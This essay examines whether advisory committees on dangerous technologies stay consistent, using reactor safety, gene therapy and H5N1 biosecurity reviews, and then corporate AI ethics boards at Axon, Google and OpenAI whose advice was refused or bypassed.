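Three American committees on dangerous technologies have given enough advice in public for outsiders to check some of it for consistency. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) has reviewed nuclear reactors since the 1950s. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, and reviewed gene therapy trials, though it lost its power to approve them. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the government on biological research that somebody could misuse. All three have had to judge dangers that hadn't yet harmed anyone, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board usually starts from an accident.

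### The Fermi reactor and the 1957 law

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up an informal reactor safety committee under the physicist Edward Teller. Teller later compared the committee's popularity to that of a traffic cop. In 1953 the AEC merged it with a committee on reactor sites to form the ACRS.

In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor, later known as Fermi 1, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in an internal report that it had too little information to assure the AEC that the reactor could run there "without public hazard". It doubted that the group could resolve the problem before the planned start date, and urged the AEC to do more experiments with reactors of this type. According to *Improving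 the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026), the AEC voted three to one that August to let construction go ahead.

The advice had some influence. The company agreed to carry out tests, and the AEC labelled the permit "conditional" to show that the reactor could not operate until the company had settled the safety questions. But the AEC kept the report secret. It refused to give Michigan's governor a copy, and offered one to its congressional oversight committee only if the committee would keep it confidential. Congress had learned of the warning from Thomas Murray, the commissioner who voted against the permit.

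Congress responded in 1957 by writing the ACRS into law. The law required the committee to review every application for a commercial reactor, and made the committee's reports public except where they contained classified information. The AEC had objected that publicity would discourage candid advice, and an insurance executive worried that it would discourage people from serving. Congressional staff thought it unreasonable to assume that experts would change their findings because the public could read them.

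An early case supports the staff. In 1959 the committee reviewed a reactor at Piqua, which used an unusual organic coolant, and would not call it free of "undue public hazard" unless the applicant installed a more substantial containment system. The applicant agreed. The case shows that the committee could still withhold a favorable finding, though it doesn't prove that publicity never softened other reports.

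The 1957 law therefore let outsiders check whether the committee's advice was consistent, without giving the committee any power over the AEC. Before the law, the committee could have given the AEC opposite advice on two similar reactors without anyone outside knowing.

### Reactors judged one at a time

The committee's basic standard barely changed. In 1956 it asked whether a reactor could operate without public hazard. By August 1966, when ACRS (1966) endorsed a second reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, the phrase was "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". In 2020 the committee reached the same conclusion about a small modular reactor in much the same words. This consistent wording is weak evidence of a coherent policy, because "undue" is as vague as "unacceptable". A better test is whether the committee made similar demands of similar plants.

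In its early years, the ACRS had little written guidance. The committee and the AEC's staff relied mostly on their engineering experience, according to *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (Nuclear News, 2023), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, who has also prepared reports for the committee's office. The members knew this was a problem, and in December 1959 they sent the AEC a letter proposing a study of the "Reactor Hazard And Criteria Problem" (NRC, *ACRS 1959 Letter Reports*).

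David Okrent, a nuclear engineer who signed the Indian Point letter as chairman, later wrote *On History of Evolution of LWR Safety in US*, a 950-page history of safety in light water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. *Fission Decisions* (Starr, 1982) reviewed Okrent's published book on the subject and found that it consisted almost entirely of separate discussions of specific problems. The committee worked in much the same way, taking up specific problems separately.

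One of those problems was where to put reactors. In the early 1960s the utility Consolidated Edison proposed to build one at Ravenswood, in New York City. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Invaluable Reactor Safety Reference*, which describes Okrent's account, explains that the AEC faced the question of why, if its reactors were safe enough for the countryside, they weren't safe enough for the city. The company withdrew the application in late 1963 and built its second reactor at Indian Point instead, so the AEC never had to answer that question for Ravenswood.

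ACRS later tried to develop a numerical index for judging proposed sites. It would compare each site with a "reference" site under the same series of hypothetical large radioactive releases. The reference site's population density at each point would be the average of the densities around Indian Point and Zion, near Chicago. This resembles casuistry, since the committee judged new sites against two particular ones. The members hoped that industry and regulators would eventually use a public version. But the committee acknowledged that it had "not fully achieved" its objective, and offered the index to the AEC's staff as a starting point for joint work.

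### New demands on each plant

The committee worked through problems as they came up, so companies that did everything it had asked for at the previous plant could still face a new demand.

| Plant | Year | Concern the committee raised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Yankee | 1964 | An accident could eject a control rod from the reactor | Designers of large reactors made changes to prevent it |
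| Malibu | 1964 | An earthquake could cause a tsunami | Opponents contested the plant, mainly over earthquakes, and nobody built it |
| Dresden 2 | 1965 | The steel vessel holding the reactor core could fail | The committee backed the plant and wrote a separate report on vessels |
| Dresden 3 | 1966 | Emergency cooling could fail and let the core melt | General Electric proposed a second way to flood the core |

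Companies complained about the reviews. ACRS (1962) acknowledged that the scheduling of safety reviews had become controversial in the industry, but said that it had no backlog and usually gave its advice well within a month of receiving the technical information. A 1961 congressional staff study had found that applicants were also frustrated at having to satisfy the AEC and then present much of the same material to the committee, which sometimes added its own conditions.

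Changing demands were a separate problem from delay. At Indian Point, the licensing board that held the public hearing noticed that the committee's requests about emergency cooling reflected a concern missing from its earlier reports. The committee had also left several matters for the company to resolve during construction, and it wanted to review one of them again once the company had settled the core design. So the company knew to expect more questions but didn't know what answers the committee would accept.

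These changes weren't necessarily incoherent. Reactors were growing quickly, and the committee worried more about meltdowns as it became less certain that the containment building would hold. A demand that suits a larger reactor may not suit a smaller one. Some of the new concerns also came from new evidence. The committee had asked about damage to reactor vessels since 1961, but grew more worried after a very large heat exchanger failed during a test in 1964. If its reports gave reasons like these, the changes would pass the third test of coherence, which requires a board to explain a change of course. They would still have surprised companies that had already designed their plants, because the reasons would have been published only with the new demands.

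The committee faced this choice over Dresden 2, when its members openly debated whether to treat vessel failure as that plant's problem or a general one. They supported construction and also wrote a general report on reactor vessels. Dresden 2 therefore went ahead before the question was settled, which is open to objection, but delaying one plant over a weakness that others might share would also have treated like cases differently. Later applicants could learn from the general report what to expect.

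The committee treated another concern more consistently. In January 1969 one of its consultants asked what would happen if a reactor failed to shut down automatically when something went wrong. The committee soon raised this in its reports on the Hatch and Brunswick plants, and each time recommended that the applicant study it.

### Writing down the design criteria

The demand for written criteria came partly from people who wanted quicker licensing. In 1965 a seven-member panel appointed by the AEC recommended that the agency develop criteria for designing nuclear plants, especially for deciding whether to permit construction. Those who signed the report of the Regulatory Review Panel (1965) included C. Rogers McCullough, the reactor committee's first chairman. ACRS (1965) replied that the panel's general framework would simplify regulation while still protecting the public.

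The AEC's staff were already working on criteria, and published a draft that November. According to the AEC's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50* (1967), the draft consisted largely of principles and objectives that the staff had already used to judge applications. The AEC received 22 sets of comments, none of which objected to having general criteria.

In March 1967 the reactor committee sent comments on a revised draft of the criteria (ACRS, *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plant Construction Permits*, 1967). The comments show that advisers who compare a written principle with their past decisions may find that they have not been enforcing it. The committee asked "Do we enforce this on GE?" about a criterion on the systems that control the nuclear reaction, and considered a backup system on General Electric's reactors "nominal only". It wrote "We do not now enforce this" about another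 criterion as it applied to two kinds of accident, one in General Electric's reactors and one in a rival design.

The comments show that practice had diverged from principle, and that the members noticed this when someone asked them to check a principle line by line. They don't show that the committee had treated the two designs unfairly, since it named a gap for each. Three months later, the AEC said in its notice that the criteria would add no new requirements and only describe the present ones more clearly. The staff had revised the text in the meantime, so the comments and the notice may both have been accurate.

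The committee also wanted room to depart from the criteria. It insisted that the AEC restore a sentence warning that unusual sites and new types of reactor would need additional criteria. The AEC included this warning in the June 1967 version, which contained 70 criteria, and asked applicants to justify any departure.

Industry then won some changes. The committee had asked for independent, and preferably different, methods of emergency cooling. Commenters on the published version said a plant didn't need two independent cooling systems, and the staff rewrote the criterion to accept a single system with enough redundancy. A draft reproduced in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request* includes both the objection and the staff's answer. The draft also changed the criteria from guidance to minimum requirements for water-cooled plants, but kept them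 as guidance for other types.

The AEC put the criteria into its regulations in February 1971. In the version that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026, departures from the criteria "must be identified and justified". This requirement is close to the third test of coherence, but it binds the companies, not the committee, which could still raise a concern that no criterion covered.

In later years the committee pressed the agency it advised for clearer principles. In May 1979 it recommended numerical goals for reactor safety, while accepting that engineers would often have to rely mainly on judgment. It drafted a trial set of goals in 1980. In 1991 it complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, used risk calculations inconsistently. A committee that gradually changed its advice to suit the agency would be unlikely to criticise that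 agency for inconsistency.

The committee has been less systematic about its own past. In the preface to its collected reports, ACRS (1985) conceded that a few "may have been unwise, and better forgotten or rescinded". This admission is candid but much less useful to later readers than the transportation board's practice of grading individual recommendations as reconsidered or superseded. Forty years later, Nourbakhsh (2025) prepared a history of the safety goals as part of a project to preserve the committee's institutional memory and give members easier access to past reasoning.

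### Reviewing only what is new

People have proposed narrowing the committee's work for as long as the law has required it to review everything. In 1961 the AEC's staff suggested that it concentrate on the most significant or novel reactors and on broad principles of safety. Congress compromised in 1962 and let the AEC decide whether the committee should review amendments to permits and licences. The committee's chairman, Frank Gifford, had asked Congress to let the committee keep the chance to review every substantial change, because nobody could yet judge reliably which small changes were harmless.

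Repeated cases take time, but they also provide the best evidence of consistency. When the committee reviewed Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, it began from its 1998 review of the smaller AP600, decided that most of its earlier findings still applied, and concentrated on the changes. In 2020 it concluded that NuScale's small reactor could operate safely, but listed several issues and asked to examine them again. When the company applied for approval of a more powerful version in 2022, the committee checked the same issues and found that the new design dealt with them. In both cases, an outsider can compare the two reviews to see whether the committee applied the same reasons, which would be impossible if it had reviewed only the first design.

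Later reviews of a familiar design yield less than early ones, as the committee itself recognised. After reviewing eight applications to extend the licences of existing reactors, it chose on its own initiative to drop a preliminary meeting and shorten the main one.

In May 2025 an executive order by President Trump required the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum, and to limit the committee's licensing reviews to issues that are truly novel and noteworthy. Bowen and colleagues point out that the order doesn't explain how to decide which issues qualify, or who should decide. They think the committee should have the final say. Meserve is a former NRC chairman, and all three openly worry about political pressure on the agency, but the order is ambiguous whether or not one agrees with it.

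The committee had reviewed all 89 licence extensions that the NRC's staff had approved by July 2025. After the executive order, the NRC exempted the Perry plant in Ohio and the Clinton plant in Illinois from its own rule requiring committee review, citing the order rather than any feature of the plants. Bowen and colleagues agree that most extensions no longer need the committee's attention, but think the NRC should change the rule instead of repeatedly exempting plants from it. The inconsistency is the NRC's, since the committee gave no advice on either plant.

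The committee has been influential in most other respects. When it recommends action, the NRC's staff publish a response, and the commissioners settle any disagreement. The committee reported that the NRC had carried out, or would carry out, about 85 per cent of its recommendations from the 2023 financial year in full and the rest at least in part.

### Guidelines backed by research grants

The committee on genetic engineering began by developing guidelines, a job the reactor committee took on late. Scientists had recently learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried about what might escape from their laboratories. NIH formed the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1975 and, according to NIH, first asked it to develop guidelines for doing such research safely. NIH published the guidelines in 1976 and has revised them many times since.

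NIH couldn't turn the guidelines into law because it funds research rather than regulating it, but it could attach conditions to its funding. The Online Ethics Center's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) describes a later example, in which NIH required every researcher and institution it funded to submit proposed gene therapy trials for advisory review. Formally, the committee only made recommendations to the director of NIH, but NIH could get others to follow them because a university that ignored the resulting rules risked losing its grants.

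For gene therapy, the committee again had written criteria before it had many cases. A subcommittee formed in 1984 worked on a document called "Points to Consider", which told researchers what to address in proposals to transfer genes into people. BioCentury's *Recombinant DNA Advisory, Committee regulatory update* (1994) describes the document as the source of the criteria for reviewing a proposal. NIH approved its first gene therapy experiment in 1990, according to NIH (1996). By then researchers could anticipate the committee's questions from the document, whereas the builders of early reactors often had to guess.

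The criteria listed points for researchers to discuss, but reviewers still had to decide whether the answers were good enough, so the committee could have applied the same points strictly to one trial and leniently to the next. The committee's mix of members also made disagreement likely. Brown, in *Zooming Through Review*, counted 14 independent scientists and nine representatives of the public.

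### Losing the power to approve

For several years, companies and researchers needed two federal approvals for each gene therapy trial. CancerNetwork reported that the FDA would not consider a proposal until the DNA committee had approved it.

The committee lost its power in stages. In 1995 NIH and the FDA outlined an agreement under which the FDA would review the trials and the two agencies would jointly choose which ones the committee should discuss in public. In May 1996 the director of NIH, Harold Varmus, decided to abolish the committee, according to BioCentury's *NIH terminating the RAC* (1996). He changed course after the public had a chance to comment. NIH (1997) described a revised plan from November 1996 as a response to public opinion, and said the plan was meant to make public discussion of gene therapy more useful. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical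 Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) dates the final change to 1997, when the committee became purely advisory and only the FDA could approve trials.

This looks like the before-and-after comparison that the studies of ethics committees lacked. If binding power keeps a board consistent, then after 1997 the committee should have more often given similar trials different advice without explaining why.

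The choice of cases would distort the result, however. Suppose the committee had always given matching advice on 95 per cent of similar pairs of routine trials and 60 per cent of similar pairs of novel ones, because novel trials are harder to judge. If nine pairs in ten were routine before the change, its overall rate of matching advice would have been 91.5 per cent. Once it saw only novel trials, the rate would fall to 60 per cent even if the members judged every trial as before, and a researcher who ignored the different mix of cases would wrongly attribute the drop to the loss of the veto.

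NIH justified the reform partly by how much scientists had learned since 1990, and better knowledge alone could make advice steadier. With fewer trials to review, the members might also have spent longer on each one. Both effects would counteract any harm from losing the veto and so hide it.

Even so, no statistics are needed to reject the prediction that the committee's written guidance would disappear along with its power. NIH kept the guidelines in force and still required the institutions it funded to submit their trials. But the guidelines belonged to NIH as much as to the committee, so their survival is better evidence of NIH's commitment to them than of how the members applied them.

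The committee lost its remaining cases for the same reason that people wanted to narrow the reactor committee's work. In 2014 the Institute of Medicine found that some gene therapy research was no longer novel or controversial enough to need special review, and that early fears about harm to third parties and society had not come true. In 2018 NIH and the FDA proposed to end the committee's role in gene therapy trials. James Wilson, the editor of a gene therapy journal, supported the proposal in an editorial titled "The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done" (Medical Xpress, 2018). The committee stopped reviewing cases in 2019.

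### Two papers on bird flu

The biosecurity board changed its advice much faster than either of the other committees, though the two cases it was judging stayed nearly the same. In October 2011 two research groups submitted papers about H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led one group, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands the other. Both groups had studied modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets.

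In December the board recommended that the journals leave out key details, in case someone used them to make and release a dangerous virus. Its members first explained their reasons on the record at the end of January, according to The Hindu's *Lab-created H5N1 viruses removed natural barriers* (2012). So for at least a month, outsiders knew less about the board's reasons than about its advice.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to examine revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, but wanted further revisions, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* by CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service and research centre at the University of Minnesota.

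The board gave two main reasons. The revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable someone to threaten public health or national security, and new evidence suggested that knowing about specific mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. The board added that preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information freely, which it called a "fundamental principle" in its evaluation. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, the board did not elaborate on the new evidence.

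The board could only make recommendations. It advised the director of NIH and the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the department then had to consult the rest of the government (NSABB press statement, 2012). The secretary agreed with the board on 20 April, according to NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*.

### Had the papers changed, or the board?

The board announced its reversal and gave reasons, so this wasn't drift. But several things had changed since December, and any of them could have changed members' votes. The researchers had revised their papers and supplied more data. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) had advised full publication. On 29 March, the first day of the board's meeting, the US government issued a policy on overseeing research that people could misuse (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, *Official Statements*,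 2013). dvm360, a veterinary news site, reported that this policy informed the board's advice.

Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that his group had been able to explain how few further mutations some circulating viruses would need, and that the board now better understood why this mattered to public health. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, since it made his paper look valuable and the board's first decision look uninformed. The new advice also brought the board closer to the WHO, according to the same article. That fits the suspicion that the board had yielded to pressure, but it fits Kawaoka's account equally well, because two groups that see the same good evidence should tend to agree.

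The votes are better evidence of whether the board simply gave in to outside opinion. The WHO wanted both papers published, so a board that had given in should have treated them alike. But six members who apparently accepted Kawaoka's paper voted against Fouchier's, so those six at least were responding to something in the papers. The votes don't show whether the other twelve were persuaded by the revisions or worn down by the controversy.

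The board may also have changed its principle. In December it worried that someone could use the details to cause harm. In March it asked whether the papers would "immediately enable" misuse, which is a higher standard for restricting publication, and it accepted that publication still carried some risk. Both decisions could follow from one principle if the papers had become safer. But if the board had raised its standard, it should have said so and applied the new standard to the next dangerous paper.

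The board could have settled much of this, without revealing any sensitive details, by saying whether it would have approved the original papers under the reasoning it adopted in March. If not, the revisions mattered, but if so, the board had changed its mind about the risk or the principle and could have explained which.

Secrecy was still a constraint. If a board changes course because of confidential evidence, outsiders can't check whether the evidence justified the change, just as Morris's adviser can't prove what she saw. A reactor designer can usually argue with the ACRS in an open meeting, but the biosecurity board could hardly publish dangerous details to justify withholding them.

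### Authority or outside demand?

The three committees acquired written criteria at different points in their work and from different people.

| Committee | Written criteria | Who wrote them | The committee's power at the time | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | Draft in 1965, regulation in 1971 | AEC staff, with the committee's comments | Advice only, but the law required the AEC to obtain it | The staff's own work and a panel that wanted simpler licensing |
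| Genetic engineering | Guidelines in 1976, "Points to Consider" in the 1980s | The committee and its subcommittee | Advice to NIH, which could attach conditions to grants | NIH asked for guidelines |
| Biosecurity | Government policy in March 2012 | The US government | Advice only | The government issued it during the dispute over the two papers |

The DNA committee, whose advice was backed by funding, had guidelines within about a year. The reactor committee, which could only advise, worked for more than a decade before anyone published general design criteria. Authority may not be why the DNA committee produced principles sooner, because the two committees had different first assignments. NIH asked its committee to write rules, while the AEC asked its committee to review reactors. If the AEC had asked for criteria in 1953, the committee might have written some, but they would probably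 have been poor because it had little experience.

The reactor committee is also the clearest evidence that a board doesn't need more power to get written principles. It had no more power over the AEC in 1971 than in 1965. But by 1971 companies wanted to know what to build, the AEC wanted to handle applications more easily, and both needed something they could read in advance. The biosecurity board's case is weaker evidence, because a policy issued during a public dispute may have been in preparation before the dispute began.

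The host agency's authority still mattered. Companies had to follow the design criteria because the AEC made them a regulation, and universities followed the DNA guidelines because NIH controlled their grants. When a principle binds the people under review, they have a reason to check whether the advisers apply it evenly. If a board publishes principles that its host never adopts, nobody outside the board has to plan around them, and fewer people will notice when its advice departs from them.

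## Company AI boards whose advice was refused or bypassed

An AI company that sets up its own advisory board can usually ignore or close it at any time, so the board's members have more reason to avoid annoying the company than the three government committees had to avoid annoying their hosts. If rejection makes advisers soften their advice, company boards are a good place to look for that effect. Axon, Google and OpenAI have all had boards that ran into public trouble, but only Axon's published enough advice for outsiders to check whether it stayed consistent over several years.

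### Axon's conditions for face recognition

Axon sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board to advise on new products but not to approve them. Axon promised to let the board discuss any new AI or policing technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, and to consult the board before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. Members had to keep products confidential until Axon made them public. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists eleven members, each of whom could receive $15,000 a year for attending two full meetings.

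The report also explains how members evaluated a product. They described a specific use and considered its benefits, and if they found no meaningful benefit, they stopped. Otherwise they considered its drawbacks and then how design could improve the balance. They discussed using face recognition to identify drivers who had forgotten their licences, to find missing people whose families had registered them, and to spot people on a local "most wanted" list. They didn't give a simple yes or no to any of these uses. For example, identifying drivers might save some people a trip to the police station, but the members didn't know how often police took people there for that reason.

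The board's members agreed that face recognition wasn't reliable enough for body cameras. They would reconsider only if it became far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. Even then they might say no, because they hadn't decided whether this use could ever be ethical. A year earlier, a coalition of civil rights groups had urged the board to treat live face recognition on body cameras as unethical in all circumstances, but the board instead based its advice on how well the technology worked, which could change.

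A later board could use these conditions as a precedent, though "far greater accuracy" is vague. Members had reason not to set a single accuracy figure, because error rates depend on lighting, distance and movement, and a false match does more harm when police are hunting a suspect than when they are looking for a lost pensioner. But they could have set a separate figure for each use.

Axon accepted part of the board's advice. The board had asked the company to commit to not developing face-matching products at all. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. The board's influence is hard to measure because Axon may not have given up anything it was about to do. The company had told the board that no Axon staff were then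 building face matching into a product.

### From number plates to Taser drones

The board's next report, *Second Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, dealt with cameras that read number plates. It found that the cameras could help police but that governments barely regulated them. The board asked governments to regulate the cameras and manufacturers to change their design, including by strictly limiting how long data was kept. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, ran the board's meetings and drafted its reports.

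Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* reports that Axon later agreed to nearly all the board's recommendations for its own plate-reading system. In 2020, Axon disconnected a feature that let the public send social media posts to the police as evidence, after the board raised concerns about privacy and faked videos.

In 2021 Axon told the board that it was planning a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), written by nine former members with the Policing Project, describes the board's work on the idea, which lasted over a year. Some members ruled out using the drones against protesters or on the border, and the board decided to consider only a pilot in which police would use a drone when an officer could not safely approach an armed person. Officers in that position often use guns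 because an ordinary Taser reaches only 25 feet.

Members then designed safeguards for the pilot. A human would have to decide on every shot, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon each time. All but one member also wanted local lawmakers to authorise its use first. A review that Axon funded found mixed evidence on whether Tasers reduce violence. One study suggested that Chicago police used force 10 per cent more often after getting Tasers, without using guns less, although incidents fell once Axon changed its training materials.

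In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot, even with every safeguard in place. The four supporters thought the safeguards were good enough, given that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The eight opponents doubted that police would follow them. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. Many enforce their own rules poorly, and officers dismissed by one agency often find work at another.

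| Product | The board's advice | Main reason | What might change the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition on body cameras | Don't deploy it | It makes too many errors, and more of them for some groups | Much greater accuracy, equal across groups |
| Number plate readers | Redesign them and regulate the whole industry | They are useful, but police use them with little oversight | Further study |
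| Taser drones | Don't run even a limited pilot | Police can't be relied on to follow the safeguards | Better police accountability |

The vote on drones fits the principles in the board's first report, because the majority applied the same concerns to a more dangerous product. In that report, the board had warned that police agencies were too numerous and had too poor a record with new technology to be allowed to use face recognition as they liked. It had also asked for democratic approval and said that any assessment should consider how police actually behave.

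The board had a reasonable basis for letting doubts about the police rule out Taser drones but not number plate readers. Plate readers were already among the most widely used surveillance systems, so rules and better designs could improve what police already had. A Taser drone from Axon might make armed police drones normal. The board made these points in separate reports, and its reasoning would have been easier to follow if it had compared the two cases directly.

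The reasons for the drone vote are also weaker evidence of a shared principle than the first report, which the whole board agreed on. Friedman and colleagues published the reasons eight months later and called them a composite that might not match any one member's thinking. Members who oppose a product for different reasons can disagree about the next one, as could the two members of the three-person board who favoured release on opposite grounds.

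### A plan for schools that the board never reviewed

On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 21 children and teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It proposed to install them in schools and other public places, where remote operators would use live cameras to find the attacker. The board had voted less than three weeks earlier and hadn't yet explained its reasons to the company. Axon told members about the plan shortly before the announcement. *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (The Markup, 2023) reports that Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, said he begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board.

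Friedman and colleagues call this a breach of Axon's promise to consult the board before such announcements or decisions. Axon could argue otherwise, because the principles printed in 2019 refer to considering and launching products but not to announcing them. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school* reports that the company later described the school drones as an idea rather than a product. But the principles also promised a discussion whenever Axon was considering a technology with substantial ethical risks, and the warning came just before the announcement, leaving little time for that discussion.

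When a company refuses a board's recommendation, the board has still applied its principles to the case and can cite its decision later. If the company bypasses the board, as when it skipped the invented board's review of the September model, the board has no decision to cite.

Outsiders could still guess what this board would have said about drones in schools. Most members had opposed a much smaller pilot, and the board had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance, which the new plan required. Axon could have replied that a school shooting is a stronger case for drones than an ordinary police standoff, because a drone might save dozens of people. But members who had considered the plan doubted it would work, since mass shooters often wear body armour and drones can't open doors.

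### Resignation as a sanction

Nine members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned on 6 June 2022. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), they said they had known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but had now "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

Sources disagree about how many members the board had. The resignation statement doesn't give a total, but the 8–4 vote means there were at least twelve, and Friedman and colleagues give twelve. Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), a press release issued on the same day as the statement, describes a 13-member board but reports the same vote. The board had eleven members in 2019.

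Since only eight members had opposed the pilot, at least one of the nine who resigned must have supported it. The Record identifies one, Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser from Chicago. She thought the pilot should go ahead but found the school plan "fanciful". The resignations were therefore not only a protest by the majority whose vote the company had disregarded.

The invented board can illustrate why members might tolerate several refusals but leave after being bypassed. Suppose the board expects to review six more models, and the company follows a third of its advice. Members who stay can expect to change two decisions. If they all resign publicly, they have an even chance of stopping the release they object to, but lose any influence over the next six. Resigning makes sense only if this release matters more than four times as much as an ordinary one. Now suppose the company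 bypasses the board, and the members conclude that it will follow only a twelfth of their future advice. They can then expect to change only half a decision by staying, so they should resign if this release matters even slightly more than an ordinary one.

Members can resign in protest only once, and it works best if most of them do it together. When two cautious members of the invented board left quietly, the remaining members recommended shorter waits. At Axon, three-quarters of the board resigned together and explained why, and the board disbanded soon afterwards.

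Axon paused the project immediately after the resignations, although Smith regretted that the members had left before the company could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The resignations also drew attention to the project. But by January 2023 Smith was promoting the idea again, and that July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Axon hadn't shipped any Taser drones at that point, but told The Markup that it was still exploring the concept.

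They also ended the board, which would otherwise have applied its own precedents. By September 2023, The Markup found that the board's reports and recommendations seemed to have disappeared from Axon's website. The record survived mainly because the board had used an outside organisation, the Policing Project, which wrote its reports and kept copies.

### Axon's second council and its face recognition trial

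In September 2022, Axon announced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Its American and British members include academics and community leaders. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup reported that an Axon executive vice president led it. An outside law professor had chaired the old board. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council reviews only a limited number of early-stage products each year. If Axon chooses which ones, the council may rarely see two similar cases.

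At first Axon published neither the council's reports nor its operating principles. It later released annual reports, and widened the 2024 report to include the work of its own Community Impact Team. The council has some continuity with its predecessor. Giles Herdale, a British policing specialist who joined the old board in early 2021 and didn't sign the resignation statement, was listed as a council member in late 2024.

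Axon (2025) said in December 2025 that it was conducting a trial of face recognition outside the United States with "insights" from the council, and that "success at this stage is not a product". The trial may be consistent with the advice Axon accepted in 2019. The technology had six years to improve, Smith had promised only to hold back "at this time", and a trial could provide the evidence about real conditions that the first board had wanted. But that board had also said the technology should "remain on the shelf" until it worked nearly equally well for different groups.

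The new council could settle the matter by publishing current error rates for each group and stating whether they meet the 2019 conditions, or by explaining why it thinks those conditions were wrong, if it does. It has no duty to follow a different board's precedents, but Axon can't claim a consistent policy on face recognition if nobody explains how the two decisions relate. The word "insights" doesn't make clear whether the council favoured the trial.

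### Google's council of 2019

In spring 2019 Google announced an external council to advise it on AI and closed it about a week later. Critics had objected to two of its members: Kay Coles James, president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of a drone company.

Google's council hadn't advised on anything, so it had no policy to assess for coherence and is a poor example of a company ignoring its advisers. It does show how easily a company can close a board that has just become embarrassing. Axon's board also met opposition at the start. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join, and the coalition's open letter questioned whether the board would be legitimate without people from heavily policed communities. The board printed the letter in its first report and tried to recruit a wider range of members, which gave it time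 to develop a policy that people could judge.

### OpenAI's well-being council and erotic chat

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, so the council's members knew what the company wanted before they had given any advice as a council. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, Altman hadn't warned his employees.

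In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its advisers on a plan to allow erotic chat in ChatGPT, and they unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotic chat could make users emotionally dependent, and that children would get around any age restriction. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told them it intended to go ahead.

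This account of the January meeting comes second-hand from The Decoder, which cites the *Wall Street Journal* but doesn't identify the newspaper's sources or the member who gave the warning. The article describes the opposition as a vote in one place and says members "pushed back" in another, so the council may not have adopted a formal recommendation. Altman made his announcement in public, however, and OpenAI itself published the statement that it remains responsible for its decisions.

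In early March OpenAI postponed the erotic mode, saying it wanted to work on other products first and citing internal concerns and technical problems. Later that month it put the project on hold indefinitely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which relies on a *Financial Times* report and again names no sources. Employees had questioned whether erotica suited the company's mission, and investors thought the likely profit too small for the risk. The age-checking system had also at times mistaken about 12 per cent of minors for adults. With some 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could affect about 12 million of them.

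OpenAI therefore did what its council had wanted, but the council may not have been the reason. The company reportedly decided to wait for long-term research on sexual chat and emotional attachment, which resembles the council's first objection, but staff and investors could have raised the same concern independently. The suspension also doesn't prove that the advice was right, since nobody saw what a launch would have done.

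One unanimous opinion is also weak evidence of coherence, especially when it rests on two objections that lead to different policies. If OpenAI next proposed an affectionate but non-sexual companion for adults, with an age check that worked perfectly, members worried about dependency should probably oppose it, while those worried mainly about children might have no objection. OpenAI's page about the council doesn't mention the dispute, so outsiders can't use it to predict which concern would prevail.

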